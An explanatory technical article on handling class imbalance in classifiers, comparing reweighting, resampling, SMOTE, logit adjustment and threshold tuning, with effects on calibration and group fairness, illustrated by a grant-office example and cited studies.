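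The assumed beta distribution affects the accuracy ceiling as much as the inputs do. If 47% of papers each had a 56% chance of acceptance and the rest had none, committees would still accept 26% of papers and disagree on 23%, but the ceiling on a balanced test would be 86%. If 12% of papers were certain to be accepted and every other paper had a 16% chance, the acceptance and disagreement rates would be the same, but the ceiling would be 74%.

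The figure also comes from one year of a different conference. Huang fitted a model of paper quality and reviewer noise to ICLR's public scores and simulated pairs of committees. For 2025, with four reviewers per paper, the simulated committees disagreed on 24% of papers. The true rate may be higher, because the same method gave 21.9% for the decided papers in the NeurIPS experiment, where the real committees disagreed on 26.6%.

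It is unclear whether ICLR's decisions are becoming less predictable. Huang found no robust trend from 2017 to 2025 after allowing for withdrawals. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) estimates that the correlation between two reviewers' ratings of the same paper, before its authors replied, fell from 0.27 in 2023 to 0.19 in 2027. The noise in final ratings showed no such trend up to 2025. The vision model's accuracy fell from 70.9% on 2025 papers to 66.5% on 2026 papers, but noisier reviewing is only one possible cause, because ICLR also cut short its discussions with authors in 2026.

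The limit on how well a model can predict decisions does not limit how well it can recognise good papers. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated reviewers moving their scores closer together after discussion, without adding new information about the papers. Agreement rose, but the selection got worse. In the 2025 simulation, 57.7% of the chosen papers were truly among the best 32%, down from 61.3%. A model that matched every committee decision would copy such mistakes.

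Some predictors beat the ceiling because they use evidence the calculation leaves out. Wen (2026), in *Decoupling Scores and Text*, predicted about 10,500 ICLR decisions from 2025 using the reviewers' own scores. Accepting every paper with an average score above 5.8 was right 90.7% of the time, and the best model reached 91.0%. Those scores come from the committee that made the decision, so they already reflect the chance element in its judgment. The best prediction from the written reviews alone was right 81% of the time. Rejecting every paper would have been right about 68% of the time at the dataset's natural class mix. Accuracy was near chance on papers with conflicting scores, much as it was for PaperScorer on middling papers.

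Better evidence allowed a model with rebalanced classes to do far better in another field. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small neural network on 66,329 records of programmers accepting or rejecting suggested code, with a loss that gave the two classes equal weight. The network was right 97.3% of the time on data with unequal classes and 92.2% on balanced data. One of its most useful inputs was the share of earlier suggestions the same programmer had accepted.

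## When does reweighting leave the decisions unchanged?

Weighting each acceptance by 7/3 should raise the grant office's acceptance rate from 17% to 42%, but it can leave the decisions almost unchanged if the classifier is a large neural network trained for long enough.

The earlier derivation of the odds shift assumed that some applications with the same score deserve a grant and others do not, so the model must give them all the same probability, somewhere between 0 and 1. A network with enough parameters can tell every training application apart. It can give each accepted application a probability near 100% and each rejected one a probability near 0%. It then makes no training mistakes for the weights to magnify, so its loss is close to zero whether an acceptance counts once or 7/3 times.

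### Why the weights fade

Many boundaries can fit the training files perfectly, so the weights could still affect which one the model learns. Suppose the office's model looks only at an applicant's number of publications, x. Every rejected applicant had 4 or fewer, and every accepted applicant had 6 or more, so any cut-off between 4 and 6 fits the files. The model's total is z = a × (x − b), where b is the cut-off and a, the steepness, sets how sharply the probability rises around b.

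When a is large, almost all the loss comes from the files nearest the cut-off. With one file at 4, one at 6 and a weight of w on acceptances, the loss is about:

w × e^(−a(6 − b)) + e^(−a(b − 4))

For a given steepness, the cut-off with the smallest loss is:

b = 5 − ln(w) / (2a)

Training keeps increasing a, because a steeper curve always brings the probabilities closer to 0 and 1. With a weight of 7/3, the best cut-off is 4.96 when a is 10 and 4.996 when a is 100. With a weight of 256, it is 4.72 when a is 10 and 4.97 when a is 100. Whatever the weight, the cut-off moves towards 5, the midpoint between the nearest files, as a increases.

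With many features, the equivalent of the midpoint is the maximum-margin boundary, which lies as far as possible from the nearest examples of both classes. Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent, which lowers the loss in small steps, moves towards this boundary if a linear model can separate the classes. *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (Kini, Oymak and colleagues, 2021) proves that any positive class weights lead to the same boundary.

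Repeating examples also fails to move the midpoint, because each copy has the same number of publications as the original. Deleting examples can move it by removing one of the nearest files. If the office dropped the rejected file with 4 publications and the next rejected file had 2, the midpoint would fall from 5 to 4.

### Cats, dogs and a weight of 256

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether ordinary neural networks behave this way. They trained image classifiers on 5,000 photographs of cats and 5,000 of dogs, using 17 weightings that ranged from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. For each weighting, they trained nine networks from different random starting points for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data). They then recorded the share of test images that each network classified as dogs.

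Early in training, the share depended strongly on the weights. After enough epochs, most weightings gave about the same share as no weighting at all. On average, 82% of the weightings gave an individual image the same label, compared with 78% agreement among networks that differed only in their random start. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the first uses majority votes over nine networks, which smooth out some of the random variation.

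Cats and dogs rarely look identical, so even an ideal classifier would rarely change its decisions when the weights change. Byrd and Lipton therefore flipped the labels of 5% of the training images. An image that looks like a cat then has a 5% chance of being labeled "dog", or odds of 1 to 19, so any weight above 19 on dogs should make an ideal classifier classify every image as a dog. The weights still had little effect, because the network also fitted the wrong labels.

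When Byrd and Lipton subsampled one class in the training set, the networks assigned more test images to the other class. Weighting the loss to make up for the removed images did not restore the balance.

They also tried several common training techniques:

- L2 regularisation, a penalty on large coefficients, restored some of the weights' effect. A likely reason is that it stops the steepness from growing. In the publications example, a steepness stuck at 10 would keep the cut-off for a weight of 256 at 4.72.
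- Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, made no such difference. It does not penalise large coefficients.
- Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, preserved some of the effect in a deeper network. Byrd and Lipton could not explain why.

With an L2 penalty, the effect of a weight depends on the penalty's strength, so the office could no longer assume that a weight of 7/3 multiplies the odds by 7/3.

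*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025) repeated the cat and dog experiment with weights up to 128 to 1 and three networks per weighting. By about epoch 230, the networks at every weighting classified half the test images as dogs, which was the true share. L2 regularisation again restored some of the weights' effect, but dropout did not. Vo also trained networks on imbalanced sets, with up to 16 images of one class for each image of the other. These networks favoured the more common class, and weighting did not correct this, even when combined with L2 regularisation.

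In Vo's experiments on simpler data, the effect of the weights depended on the model's flexibility. On points arranged in two interlocking crescents, logistic regression could not separate the classes, and its final boundary depended on the weights. A small neural network separated them perfectly, and its final boundary was nearly the same under every weighting. However, weights improved the same kind of network on an imbalanced version of the crescents, so their effect does not always fade completely.

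### Models between the two extremes

Many models are neither simple enough for the ideal odds shift nor flexible enough to ignore weights. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied a common case, in which an analyst takes a large trained network and retrains only its last layer. They derived the weight on the rare class that equalises the two recalls:

weight = R + (R − 1) × δ / (2π − δ)

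Here R is the number of common cases for each rare one, π is the rare class's share of the data, and δ is the number of features divided by the number of training cases. The formula assumes bell curves of equal width, a squared-error loss and a large dataset. For the office's 1,000 files, R is 7/3 and π is 0.3, which gives these weights:

| Features in the model | Weight needed to equalise the recalls |
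|---|---|
| Very few | 2.33 |
| 100 | 2.6 |
| 200 | 3 |
| 500 | 9 |
| 600 or more | No weight is large enough |

In tests on photographs, Stromberg and colleagues also found that the best weight was larger when they had fewer training images.

The effect of reweighting also depends on how long the network trains. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four handwritten digits, with 100 images each of two digits and 10 each of the others. Without reweighting, the network learned to tell the two common digits apart by step 40, common digits from rare ones by step 150, and the two rare digits from each other at step 183. With reweighting, it learned all of these distinctions by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, reweighting changes how quickly the network learns each distinction but not the solution it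 reaches at the end of training.

### Fine-tuned language models

Developers usually adapt a language model with a short training run, which may end before the effect of the class weights fades. Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned the language model BERT to judge whether two sentences had the same meaning. With the more extreme weights, the share of pairs that BERT called equivalent took over 100 epochs to settle, whereas developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four. *Automated item evaluation* (2026), for example, describes a language model trained for three epochs to accept or reject test items, with class weights and a mild penalty on large coefficients. The weights should still have some effect in such a run.

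The most recent evidence is indirect, because Heimann and Jacob (2026), in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, weighted parts of each answer instead of class labels. In their legal data, citations took up 81% of the loss and the answers themselves only 5%. Giving each part equal weight raised a 9-billion-parameter model's AUC on the legal questions it had trained on from 0.65 to 0.76. A smaller model fine-tuned on maths problems refused 81.0% of harmful requests after ordinary training and 85.7% after training with equal weights. The weights clearly affected these models, but the main runs lasted only three epochs, so they don't show what longer training would do.

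Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, chose the 2.5% of training examples expected to most influence how often a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. Doubling the weight of those examples, or deleting them, had small and inconsistent effects on four language models, while rewriting their answers had large effects in the intended direction. Because the study weighted selected examples and not a whole class, it suggests only that a weight may not have its intended effect.

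Changing the mix of examples has helped in some fine-tuning runs. In *Benchmarking LLMs for Threat Level Determination* (2026), models trained on the full, imbalanced data predicted the most common level, "Low", in over 90% of test cases. Reducing every level to 111 training examples substantially improved the average score across levels. But in *HealthSLM-Bench* (2025), small language models generally performed worse after the rarer examples were oversampled by repeating them. The researchers suspect that the copies amplified noise in those examples.

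### Shifting the scores inside the loss

Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, build the class mix into the loss in a different way. A classifier with several classes gives each class k a score f_k, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. Their loss adds the logarithm of each class's training share, π_k, to its score. For an example whose true class is y, the loss is:

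loss = −ln[ e^(f_y + τ ln π_y) / Σ_k e^(f_k + τ ln π_k) ]

The setting τ is usually 1. With two classes, the difference from weighting is easy to see. If z is the score for acceptance minus the score for rejection, the office's loss on an accepted file is:

- 7/3 × ln(1 + e^(−z)) with class weights;
- ln(1 + 7/3 × e^(−z)) with logit adjustment.

Logit adjustment changes the score inside the logarithm, whereas a class weight multiplies the whole loss. During training, the boundary between the classes lies at z = ln(7/3), or 0.847, because the adjusted loss allows for the rarity of acceptances. When the office uses the model, it leaves out the adjustment and accepts any application with z above 0. Under ideal conditions, this multiplies the odds by 7/3, just as weighting does. An analyst can instead train normally and subtract τ ln π_k from the scores afterwards.

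Menon and colleagues trained classifiers on a version of the CIFAR-10 image collection in which the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest. Using the adjusted loss reduced the average error rate across classes from 27.2% to 22.3%, and adjusting the scores after training instead reduced it to 22.6%.

Kini and colleagues compared more methods on the same kind of data. The table shows accuracy on test sets with equal numbers of each class.

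| Training method | Class sizes fall gradually | Half the classes are rare |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 71.9% | 62.7% |
| Resampling | 71.2% | 65.0% |
| Class weights | 72.6% | 67.3% |
| Logit adjustment | 80.8% | 78.2% |
| Multiplying the scores | 79.6% | 73.3% |
| Logit adjustment and multiplying | 80.8% | 79.1% |

The last three methods were tuned on the same images used for the final scores, which favours them. Even so, class weights gained only 0.7 points in the first column, while logit adjustment gained 8.9.

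The effect of logit adjustment can also fade. In the publications example, its cut-off is 5 − 0.847/a, which again approaches 5 as the curve gets steeper. Kini and colleagues prove the general result for linear models on separable data. To fix this, they multiply z by a different factor for each class. If the factor for rejections is 7/3 times the factor for acceptances, the cut-off settles at 4.6, where the nearest accepted file is 7/3 times as far away as the nearest rejected one. But early in training these factors push the model towards the more common class, so Kini and colleagues combine them with logit adjustment. Logit adjustment still did well in their image experiments, possibly because training stopped long before the limit that the theorem describes.

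Cortes, Mohri and Zhong (2025) prove in *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions* that only τ = 1 guarantees the best balanced accuracy, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model. Analysts often still tune τ because neural networks' probabilities are often inaccurate.

A method can change the decisions without improving the ranking of cases. *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) compared six losses for identifying cell types. Logit adjustment found more of the rare cells but had the lowest precision on them, mainly because it moved the threshold. A class-balanced loss improved both recall and precision.

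### Measuring the acceptance rate

The weights in a training script are therefore a poor guide to a model's decisions. An analyst can't assume that the weights have no effect either, because *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) found that reweighting changed the error rates of all six types of classifier it tested, including a neural network. Training accuracy gives a first hint, since the weights may have lost their effect if the model gets nearly every training label right.

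The office can check whether reweighting changes the decisions by training the same model with and without weights and comparing their acceptance rates on new applications, which don't need labels. Under ideal conditions the rates would be 17% and 42%, a gap that 100 new applications would usually reveal. The comparison would not work on the training files, because a network that fits every label accepts exactly 300 of them under any weighting. The office should test the version of the model it plans to use, since a few more epochs can change the result.

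This check also matters before correcting the probabilities to undo a weight. If the weight's effect had already faded, the correction would remove a shift that was no longer there, and the office would reject too many applications. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) avoids this problem by averaging a model's predicted probabilities to estimate the class mix it has learned, then correcting for that mix instead of the label counts. The correction raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.7 points on two large image collections, in models that already used other remedies for imbalance.

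## Is it better to rebalance the data or to move the decision threshold afterwards?

Moving the threshold is usually better for an analyst who already has the labelled cases and a model with reasonably accurate probabilities. It allows the same trade-off between false accepts and false rejects as rebalancing, without changing the probabilities. Rebalancing has advantages when data or computing time is scarce, or when nobody will be able to tune a threshold later.

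### Setting the threshold from the costs

The threshold that Elkan derived, given earlier, comes from comparing two expected costs. If an application has a probability p of deserving a grant, accepting it costs (1 − p) × c_FA on average, where c_FA is the cost of a false accept. Rejecting it costs p × c_FR on average, where c_FR is the cost of a false reject. Accepting costs no more than rejecting when p is at least:

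threshold = c_FA / (c_FA + c_FR)

Only the ratio of the two costs affects the threshold.

In a scikit-learn example based on German loan data, lending to a bad risk costs five times as much as turning away a good one. The lender should therefore approve only applicants whose chance of repaying is at least 5/(5 + 1), or about 83%. For an applicant with an 80% chance, lending costs 0.2 × 5 = 1 on average and refusing costs 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the lender should refuse.

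If the grant office had the same costs, its options for 1,000 applications would be these:

| Decision rule | Applications accepted | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reject everyone | 0 | 300 |
| Original model, threshold 50% | 171 | 501 |
| Rebalanced model, threshold 50% | 423 | 1,173 |
| Original model, threshold 83% | 9 | 298 |

With these costs, the model is hardly worth using, and rebalancing makes the results much worse because it moves the acceptance rate in the wrong direction.

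Balancing the classes makes a missed case count more than a false alarm by a factor equal to the ratio of non-cases to cases, which can be extreme. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, retrained models on ten clinical datasets after balancing the classes. Balancing made a missed case count 1.9 times as much as a false alarm in a dataset where 35% of women had diabetes, and 53 times as much in one where 1.85% of blood-sugar readings from intensive care were dangerously low. These ratios depend only on how common each outcome was, so a hospital that added more healthy patients to its data would unintentionally raise the assumed harm of a missed case.

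A threshold makes the relative weight of false positives and false negatives explicit, and people can change it without retraining the model. Two hospitals that disagree about how bad unnecessary surgery is can use the same predicted probabilities with different thresholds.

The formula gives the threshold with the lowest cost only if the probabilities are accurate. Lecture slides from SLDS LMU, a statistics and data science group in Munich, use the German loans with a cost ratio of three to one, for which the formula gives 75%. For XGBoost, a method that adds up many small decision trees, the threshold with the lowest cost in practice was substantially different. The slides recommend measuring the cost of many thresholds on validation data and choosing the one with the lowest cost. If two thresholds tie, they recommend the one whose neighbours also have low costs.

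### What rebalancing does to the probabilities

The fully rebalanced grant classifier's predictions average 46%, but only 30% of applications deserve a grant. Its expected calibration error is about 0.16, compared with zero for the original classifier.

van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, measured this damage in logistic regression. They predicted whether an ovarian tumour was malignant from the patient's age and two measurements of the tumour. Their data covered 3,369 premenopausal women, about 20% of whom had a malignant tumour. They trained on the data as it stood and after undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE, then tested every model on 674 women with the natural mix.

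At a threshold of 50%, the model trained on the natural mix found 31% of the malignant tumours and correctly identified 96% of the benign ones. Lowering the threshold to 19%, the share of malignant tumours in the training data, made it perform much like the rebalanced models at 50%. All of these found 69% to 75% of the malignant tumours and correctly identified 74% to 78% of the benign ones. The AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 for every model.

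The rebalanced models' log-odds were too high by 1.32 to 1.50, and the theory described earlier predicts 1.44, or ln(0.808/0.192). In simulations where 1% of patients had the outcome, the excess was at least 4.5, close to the predicted ln(99) of 4.6, which is enough to turn a 1% risk into a 50% risk.

To measure what such errors cost, van den Goorbergh and colleagues used net benefit, which counts true positives and subtracts a penalty for each false positive. For a threshold t and N cases, it is:

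net benefit = (true accepts − false accepts × t / (1 − t)) / N

At a threshold of 50%, each false accept cancels one true accept. The original grant classifier has a net benefit of (109 − 62)/1,000, or 0.047, and the rebalanced one has (207 − 216)/1,000, or −0.009. A negative value is worse than rejecting everyone, which scores zero. In the ovarian data, the rebalanced models had a negative net benefit at thresholds of 30% and above. Doctors who used these models' uncorrected probabilities at those thresholds would do more harm than if they referred nobody for treatment.

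Tree-based models also lose calibration, but how much depends on the method. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) compared methods on five public datasets with 1.9 to 70 common cases for each rare one. The models were random forests, which average many decision trees, and gradient boosting, which adds trees one at a time to correct earlier errors. Liu repeated every test with ten random seeds and rebalanced only the training data. The table shows averages across all datasets and both models. F1 combines precision and recall on the rare class, and higher is better.

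| Method | Calibration error (ECE) | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rebalancing | 0.052 | 0.850 | 0.530 |
| Class weights | 0.058 | 0.861 | 0.533 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.867 | 0.546 |
| Random oversampling | 0.064 | 0.863 | 0.545 |
| Random undersampling | 0.186 | 0.839 | 0.555 |
| SMOTE, then Platt scaling | 0.021 | 0.848 | 0.511 |
| SMOTE, then isotonic regression | 0.025 | 0.846 | 0.508 |

Undersampling has the best F1 and by far the worst calibration, so an analyst who looked only at F1 would choose it. F1 can rise without any improvement in the model. Lowering the original grant classifier's threshold from 50% to 30% raises its F1 from 0.46 to 0.57, matching the rebalanced classifier's score.

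The worst calibration came from a dataset with 70 common cases for each rare one. Undersampling cut its training set to about 50 examples, and the calibration error rose from 0.008 to 0.395. As a control, Liu trained a random forest on a balanced random sample of the same size and got almost the same error, 0.397. Liu attributed the error more to the tiny training set than to the resampling.

The control does not separate those causes, because its sample was balanced too. A model that learned nothing from balanced labels would give every case a 50% chance of being positive. Only 1.4% of the cases in this dataset are positive, so its calibration error would be about 0.49 however many examples it had seen. A sample of 50 with the natural mix would have been a better control, though it would often have contained no positive cases. Undersampling also did harm when plenty of data remained. On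 a dataset of 8,000 people's incomes, it left about 3,000 training examples but raised the error from 0.022 to 0.123.

Andersen and colleagues found a similar pattern in medicine. Their ten datasets covered 605,842 patients and outcomes such as undiagnosed diabetes, sepsis deaths and heart disease. They invited the researchers behind several published models to retrain those models, changing only the class mix. Across all the models, the median change in AUC was between −0.002 and −0.01, depending on the method.

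Full balancing raised the median Brier score by 0.029 to 0.080. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. For undiagnosed diabetes, which 4% of people in the data had, undersampling raised an XGBoost model's score from 0.027 to 0.184 and left its AUC at 0.83. Predicting a 4% risk for everyone would have scored 0.038. The study tested only full balancing, so milder rebalancing might do less damage.

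### Repairing the probabilities

An analyst can recalibrate a trained model by comparing its outputs with the outcomes of labelled cases it has not seen. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that converts each output into a corrected probability. Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down. Each method more than halved the calibration error of Liu's SMOTE models, bringing it below that of the untreated models.

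Untreated tree models can also be badly calibrated. Before rebalancing, gradient boosting had a calibration error of 0.082, compared with 0.023 for random forests. Liu did not recalibrate the untreated models, so the experiment cannot show that SMOTE followed by recalibration is better than recalibration alone. The recalibrated SMOTE models also had slightly lower AUC and F1 than the untreated ones. F1 probably fell because recalibration undoes the shift in scores that made the models accept more cases at the 50% threshold. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues point out that rebalancing and then recalibrating is worth the effort only if rebalancing improves the model's ability to separate the classes.

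#### Why the correction formula fails for SMOTE

The correction formula from earlier needs no new labels. It suits random undersampling, which changes only the class mix.

The formula did not improve calibration for gradient boosting models trained with SMOTE. Liu found an average calibration error of 0.090 before the correction and 0.096 after it, while isotonic regression reduced the error to 0.026. On the income data, the formula raised the error from 0.035 to 0.082.

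Liu hypothesizes that this happens because SMOTE invents cases between real ones, which changes what the rare class looks like as well as how common it is. Another contributing cause may be that SMOTE had barely shifted the models' probabilities. On the income data, it raised the calibration error averaged over both kinds of model only from 0.022 to 0.024, whereas undersampling raised it to 0.123. The formula assumes that the model's probabilities fully reflect the 50% training prior, so it pushes them too low when they don't. The same thing happens when the effect of class weights on a neural network has faded.

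#### SMOTE against plain copying

Xia and Klusowski explain mathematically why invented cases can be worse than copies. They split a rebalanced model's error into the error it would have if trained on truly balanced data and a penalty for any difference between the added cases and real ones.

Plain copying gives about the same total error as training on a balanced dataset with twice as many cases as the rare class has. SMOTE has that error plus the extra term described earlier, which grows with the number of features because the nearest neighbours get further apart.

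The theory predicts that the ratio of SMOTE's error to that of copying grows roughly as n^(1/2 − 1/m), where n is the number of rare cases and m the number of features. With two features, the ratio stays constant. With 20 features, the expression is about 13 for 300 rare cases and 37 for 3,000, because the error from copying shrinks faster than SMOTE's as rare cases are added.

Xia and Klusowski tested this with logistic regression on simulated data in which 90% of cases were in the common class. SMOTE had the larger error in nearly every simulation, and the ratio between the two errors grew with the number of features. The prediction compares upper limits on the error and ignores constant factors, so the figures of 13 and 37 are only a rough guide. The theory for SMOTE also assumes that a small change in a case's features changes the model's output only slightly, which isn't true of decision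 trees. Liu's tree models had a marginally higher AUC with SMOTE than with copying.

### Training on the costs or adjusting afterwards

An analyst who knows how harmful each kind of error is could also weight the training loss accordingly. The chest X-ray and photograph experiments by Autor and colleagues, described earlier, compared this with training normally and adjusting the predictions afterwards. In six of the seven tests, they gave one class 99 times the weight of each of the others, which could reflect either the harm of missing it or its rarity. In the seventh, they weighted every X-ray class in inverse proportion to its frequency. They judged both approaches by the weighted loss, which the weighted training was designed to minimise.

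| Class given extra weight | Loss, weighted training | Loss, adjusted afterwards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% |
| Lung infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
| Every X-ray class, weighted by rarity | 0.723 | 0.696 | 3.7% |
| Cats | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% |
| Maple trees | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% |

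Each figure is the average of five training runs. In every test except lung infiltration, the worst run adjusted after training beat the best run with weighted training.

Autor and colleagues argue that weights give a model the right incentive for choosing an answer but leave it less to gain from learning. For example, with a weight of 99 on pneumonia cases, the best output is 92% for an X-ray with a 10% chance of showing pneumonia and 99% for one with a 50% chance. Those outputs are so close that learning to tell the two X-rays apart hardly lowers the loss. In ordinary training the best outputs would be 10% and 50%, so learning the difference would lower the loss much more.

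The improvement in actual decisions was smaller. A weighted score for correct decisions rose by 5.8% for pneumonia and did not change for enlarged hearts or lung infiltration. Autor and colleagues found that ordinary training with no adjustment did worst on the weighted measures, clearly behind weighted training. Their theory allows for cases where weights help learning, because weights strengthen the incentive to learn when probabilities are close to 0% or 100%.

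Tuning thresholds also worked better than adding synthetic data in a small comparison. *Beyond Synthetic Augmentation* (Gittlin, 2025) tested seven kinds of model on one dataset of credit card defaults and one of incomes. On the credit data, logistic regression had a balanced accuracy of 0.603 with neither method, 0.650 with SMOTE and 0.687 with tuned thresholds. Adding SMOTE to the tuned thresholds lowered it to 0.663. Gittlin tuned a separate threshold for each sex in the credit data and for each racial group in the income data, which may account for some of the advantage.

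### When rebalancing is worth doing

The case for rebalancing is strongest when choosing which training examples to collect or keep. Weiss and Provost studied which class mix is best when a budget allows only a fixed number of training examples. One of their datasets, used to distinguish business phone lines from residential ones, was made by condensing about 600 million call records into 650,000 examples, because preparing more would have cost too much.

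No single mix of classes in the training data was best for the decision trees. On 9 of the 26 datasets, the natural mix gave a clearly higher error rate than the best mix, which sometimes had more rare cases than the natural one and sometimes fewer. An equal mix was never among the best for error rate on the 12 most imbalanced datasets, but it was among the best for AUC on 19 of all 26.

The gains in AUC could be large. In one task, recognising the letter A, As made up 3.9% of the examples, so a training set of fewer than 600 examples with the natural mix included only about 23 of them. Raising their share to 80% increased the AUC from 0.77 to 0.95. Undersampling an existing dataset does not bring this benefit, because it adds no rare cases. Weiss and Provost also found that the choice of mix tended to matter less as the training set grew.

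A model trained on the natural mix may also estimate small probabilities too roughly for a later correction to work well. Suppose 1% of cases are positive and the analyst corrects the model for a setting where half are. A prediction of 1% becomes 50%, but a prediction of 0.5% becomes 33%, so an error of half a percentage point grows to about 17 points. Xia and Klusowski's upper limit on the error after such a correction grows as the rare class gets rarer. It is about 1.8 times their limit for rebalanced training when 30% of cases are positive and 10 times when 1% are. In the simulations by van den Goorbergh and colleagues, however, the model trained on the natural mix never had a lower median AUC than the rebalanced ones, even when only 1% of patients had the outcome.

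Rebalancing occasionally improves the ranking of real cases. In the 3.7 million intensive care blood-sugar readings that Andersen and colleagues used, undersampling raised a random forest's AUC from 0.88 to 0.91. They suggest that removing common cases may have led the trees to choose more useful splits. But the Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118, and a measure based on precision and recall, which depends more on the highest-ranked cases, fell from 0.22 to 0.19.

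Some users mainly want to miss as few rare cases as possible. In *The Impact of Class Rebalancing Techniques on the Performance and Interpretation*, Tantithamthavorn, Hassan and Matsumoto (2018) predicted which parts of a program contain bugs, using 101 datasets and seven kinds of model. Rebalancing raised recall, lowered precision and left the AUC unchanged. They recommend rebalancing for teams that want to find more of the bugs, although lowering the threshold would also raise recall.

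They advise against rebalancing for people who want to learn from the model what causes bugs, because it changed which features looked most important. In logistic regression, only 55% to 62% of the top-ranked features in the rebalanced models were also top-ranked in the original ones. Liu found much less change on the German loans, where feature importances before and after SMOTE had a rank correlation of 0.96.

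Rebalancing is also practical for software that always uses a 50% threshold, or for users who receive only a decision and never see a probability. It avoids the risk of tuning a threshold badly on a few labelled cases, as happened when Konan and colleagues' tuned threshold turned a strong lean towards rejection into a strong lean towards acceptance. If the classes will be equally common in use, a balanced training set already has the right prior.

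When the common class is very large, undersampling it saves computing time, and the analyst can still set the threshold from the costs of errors. Suppose a bank has records of 1,000 fraudulent payments and a million legitimate ones. If it trains a model on all the fraudulent payments and a random 5,000 of the legitimate ones, or one in 200, the model's odds of fraud are 200 times too high.

If missing a fraud costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, the bank should flag a payment when the true odds of fraud are at least 1 to 20. The model inflates those odds to 10 to 1, so the bank should flag payments that the model scores at 91% or higher. At a threshold of 50%, it would flag any payment with true odds of 1 to 200 or higher, as if a missed fraud cost 200 times as much as a false alarm.

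## Who bears the errors when groups have different base rates?

The weights described so far depend only on the label, so they treat every acceptance alike. Analysts who worry that a model is unfair to a group, such as women or an ethnic minority, often weight by group as well. If the groups' base rates truly differ, weighting by group makes the model miss more deserving cases in the group where such cases are more common. This effect is greatest when that group is small.

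### Weighting by group and label

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe the standard method, which they call reweighing. One of their examples is an employment bureau whose records show companies favouring white men for board positions. A model trained on those records would copy the preference. Reweighing gives each training example this weight:

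weight = expected share / observed share

The observed share is the fraction of the data with that example's group and label. The expected share is what the fraction would be if group and label were unrelated, which is the group's share of the data times the label's share. In Kamiran and Calders's example, companies accepted four of five male job applicants and two of five female applicants. Accepted women would make up 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the data if sex and acceptance were unrelated, but they make up 20%, so each gets a weight of 30/20 = 1.5.

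Suppose the grant office's 1,000 past applications came from two groups, and the office decided every case correctly. Group A sent 200 applications, of which 100 deserved a grant, and Group B sent 800, of which 200 did.

| Group and label | Applications | Expected if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, accepted | 100 | 60 | 0.60 |
| A, rejected | 100 | 140 | 1.40 |
| B, accepted | 200 | 240 | 1.20 |
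| B, rejected | 600 | 560 | 0.93 |

After weighting, acceptances make up 30% of each group's total, so knowing an applicant's group no longer helps to predict the label.

As in a single population, the weights multiply the odds within each group by the weight on acceptances divided by the weight on rejections. The weight on a group's acceptances is the overall acceptance rate divided by the group's own rate, and the weight on its rejections follows the same pattern. In a logistic regression that knows each applicant's group, the log-odds therefore change by:

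shift = logit(overall rate) − logit(group's rate)

Here logit(p) is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The shift is −0.847 for Group A and +0.251 for Group B. Both shifts are towards the overall rate of 30%, but Group A's is more than three times as large because Group B supplies most of the data, so the overall rate is closer to Group B's.

The next table shows the effect on decisions, if scores follow the same two bell curves in each group and the threshold is 50%.

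| Group | Training | Deserving accepted | Undeserving accepted | Acceptance rate | Deserving rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No weights | 69 of 100 | 31 of 100 | 50% | 31% |
| A | Reweighed | 36 of 100 | 9 of 100 | 23% | 64% |
| B | No weights | 55 of 200 | 33 of 600 | 11% | 73% |
| B | Reweighed | 73 of 200 | 53 of 600 | 16% | 64% |

Without weights, the model rejects 31% of deserving applicants in Group A and 73% in Group B. Reweighing eliminates this gap, but nearly four-fifths of the change comes from rejecting more deserving applicants in Group A. Accuracy falls from 76.0% to 74.7%. The reweighed model accepts the same 171 applications as the original grant classifier, which did not have group membership as an input.

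### The November 2026 simulations

*Reweighting is not Harmless* measured the effect for smaller differences in base rate. The researchers simulated two groups. Group A was either a fifth or half of the population, with a base rate of 7%, 10% or 13.5%, and Group B's base rate was always 10%. They ran each of these six conditions 3,000 times. Each time, they simulated 10,000 people with correct labels, trained six classifiers on 70% of them and tested on the rest. The classifiers were two logistic regressions, a decision tree, two methods that combine many trees, and a small neural network.

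The table shows what reweighing did to the group with the higher base rate, using logistic regression.

| Higher-rate group's share of the population | Base rates (higher, lower) | Flagged before | Flagged after | Rise in share of cases missed | Extra missed cases per 10,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13.5%, 10% | 12.6% | 11.1% | 6.1 points | 82 |
| 50% | 13.5%, 10% | 12.6% | 11.7% | 3.6 points | 48 |
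| 50% | 10%, 7% | 8.5% | 7.5% | 5.3 points | 53 |
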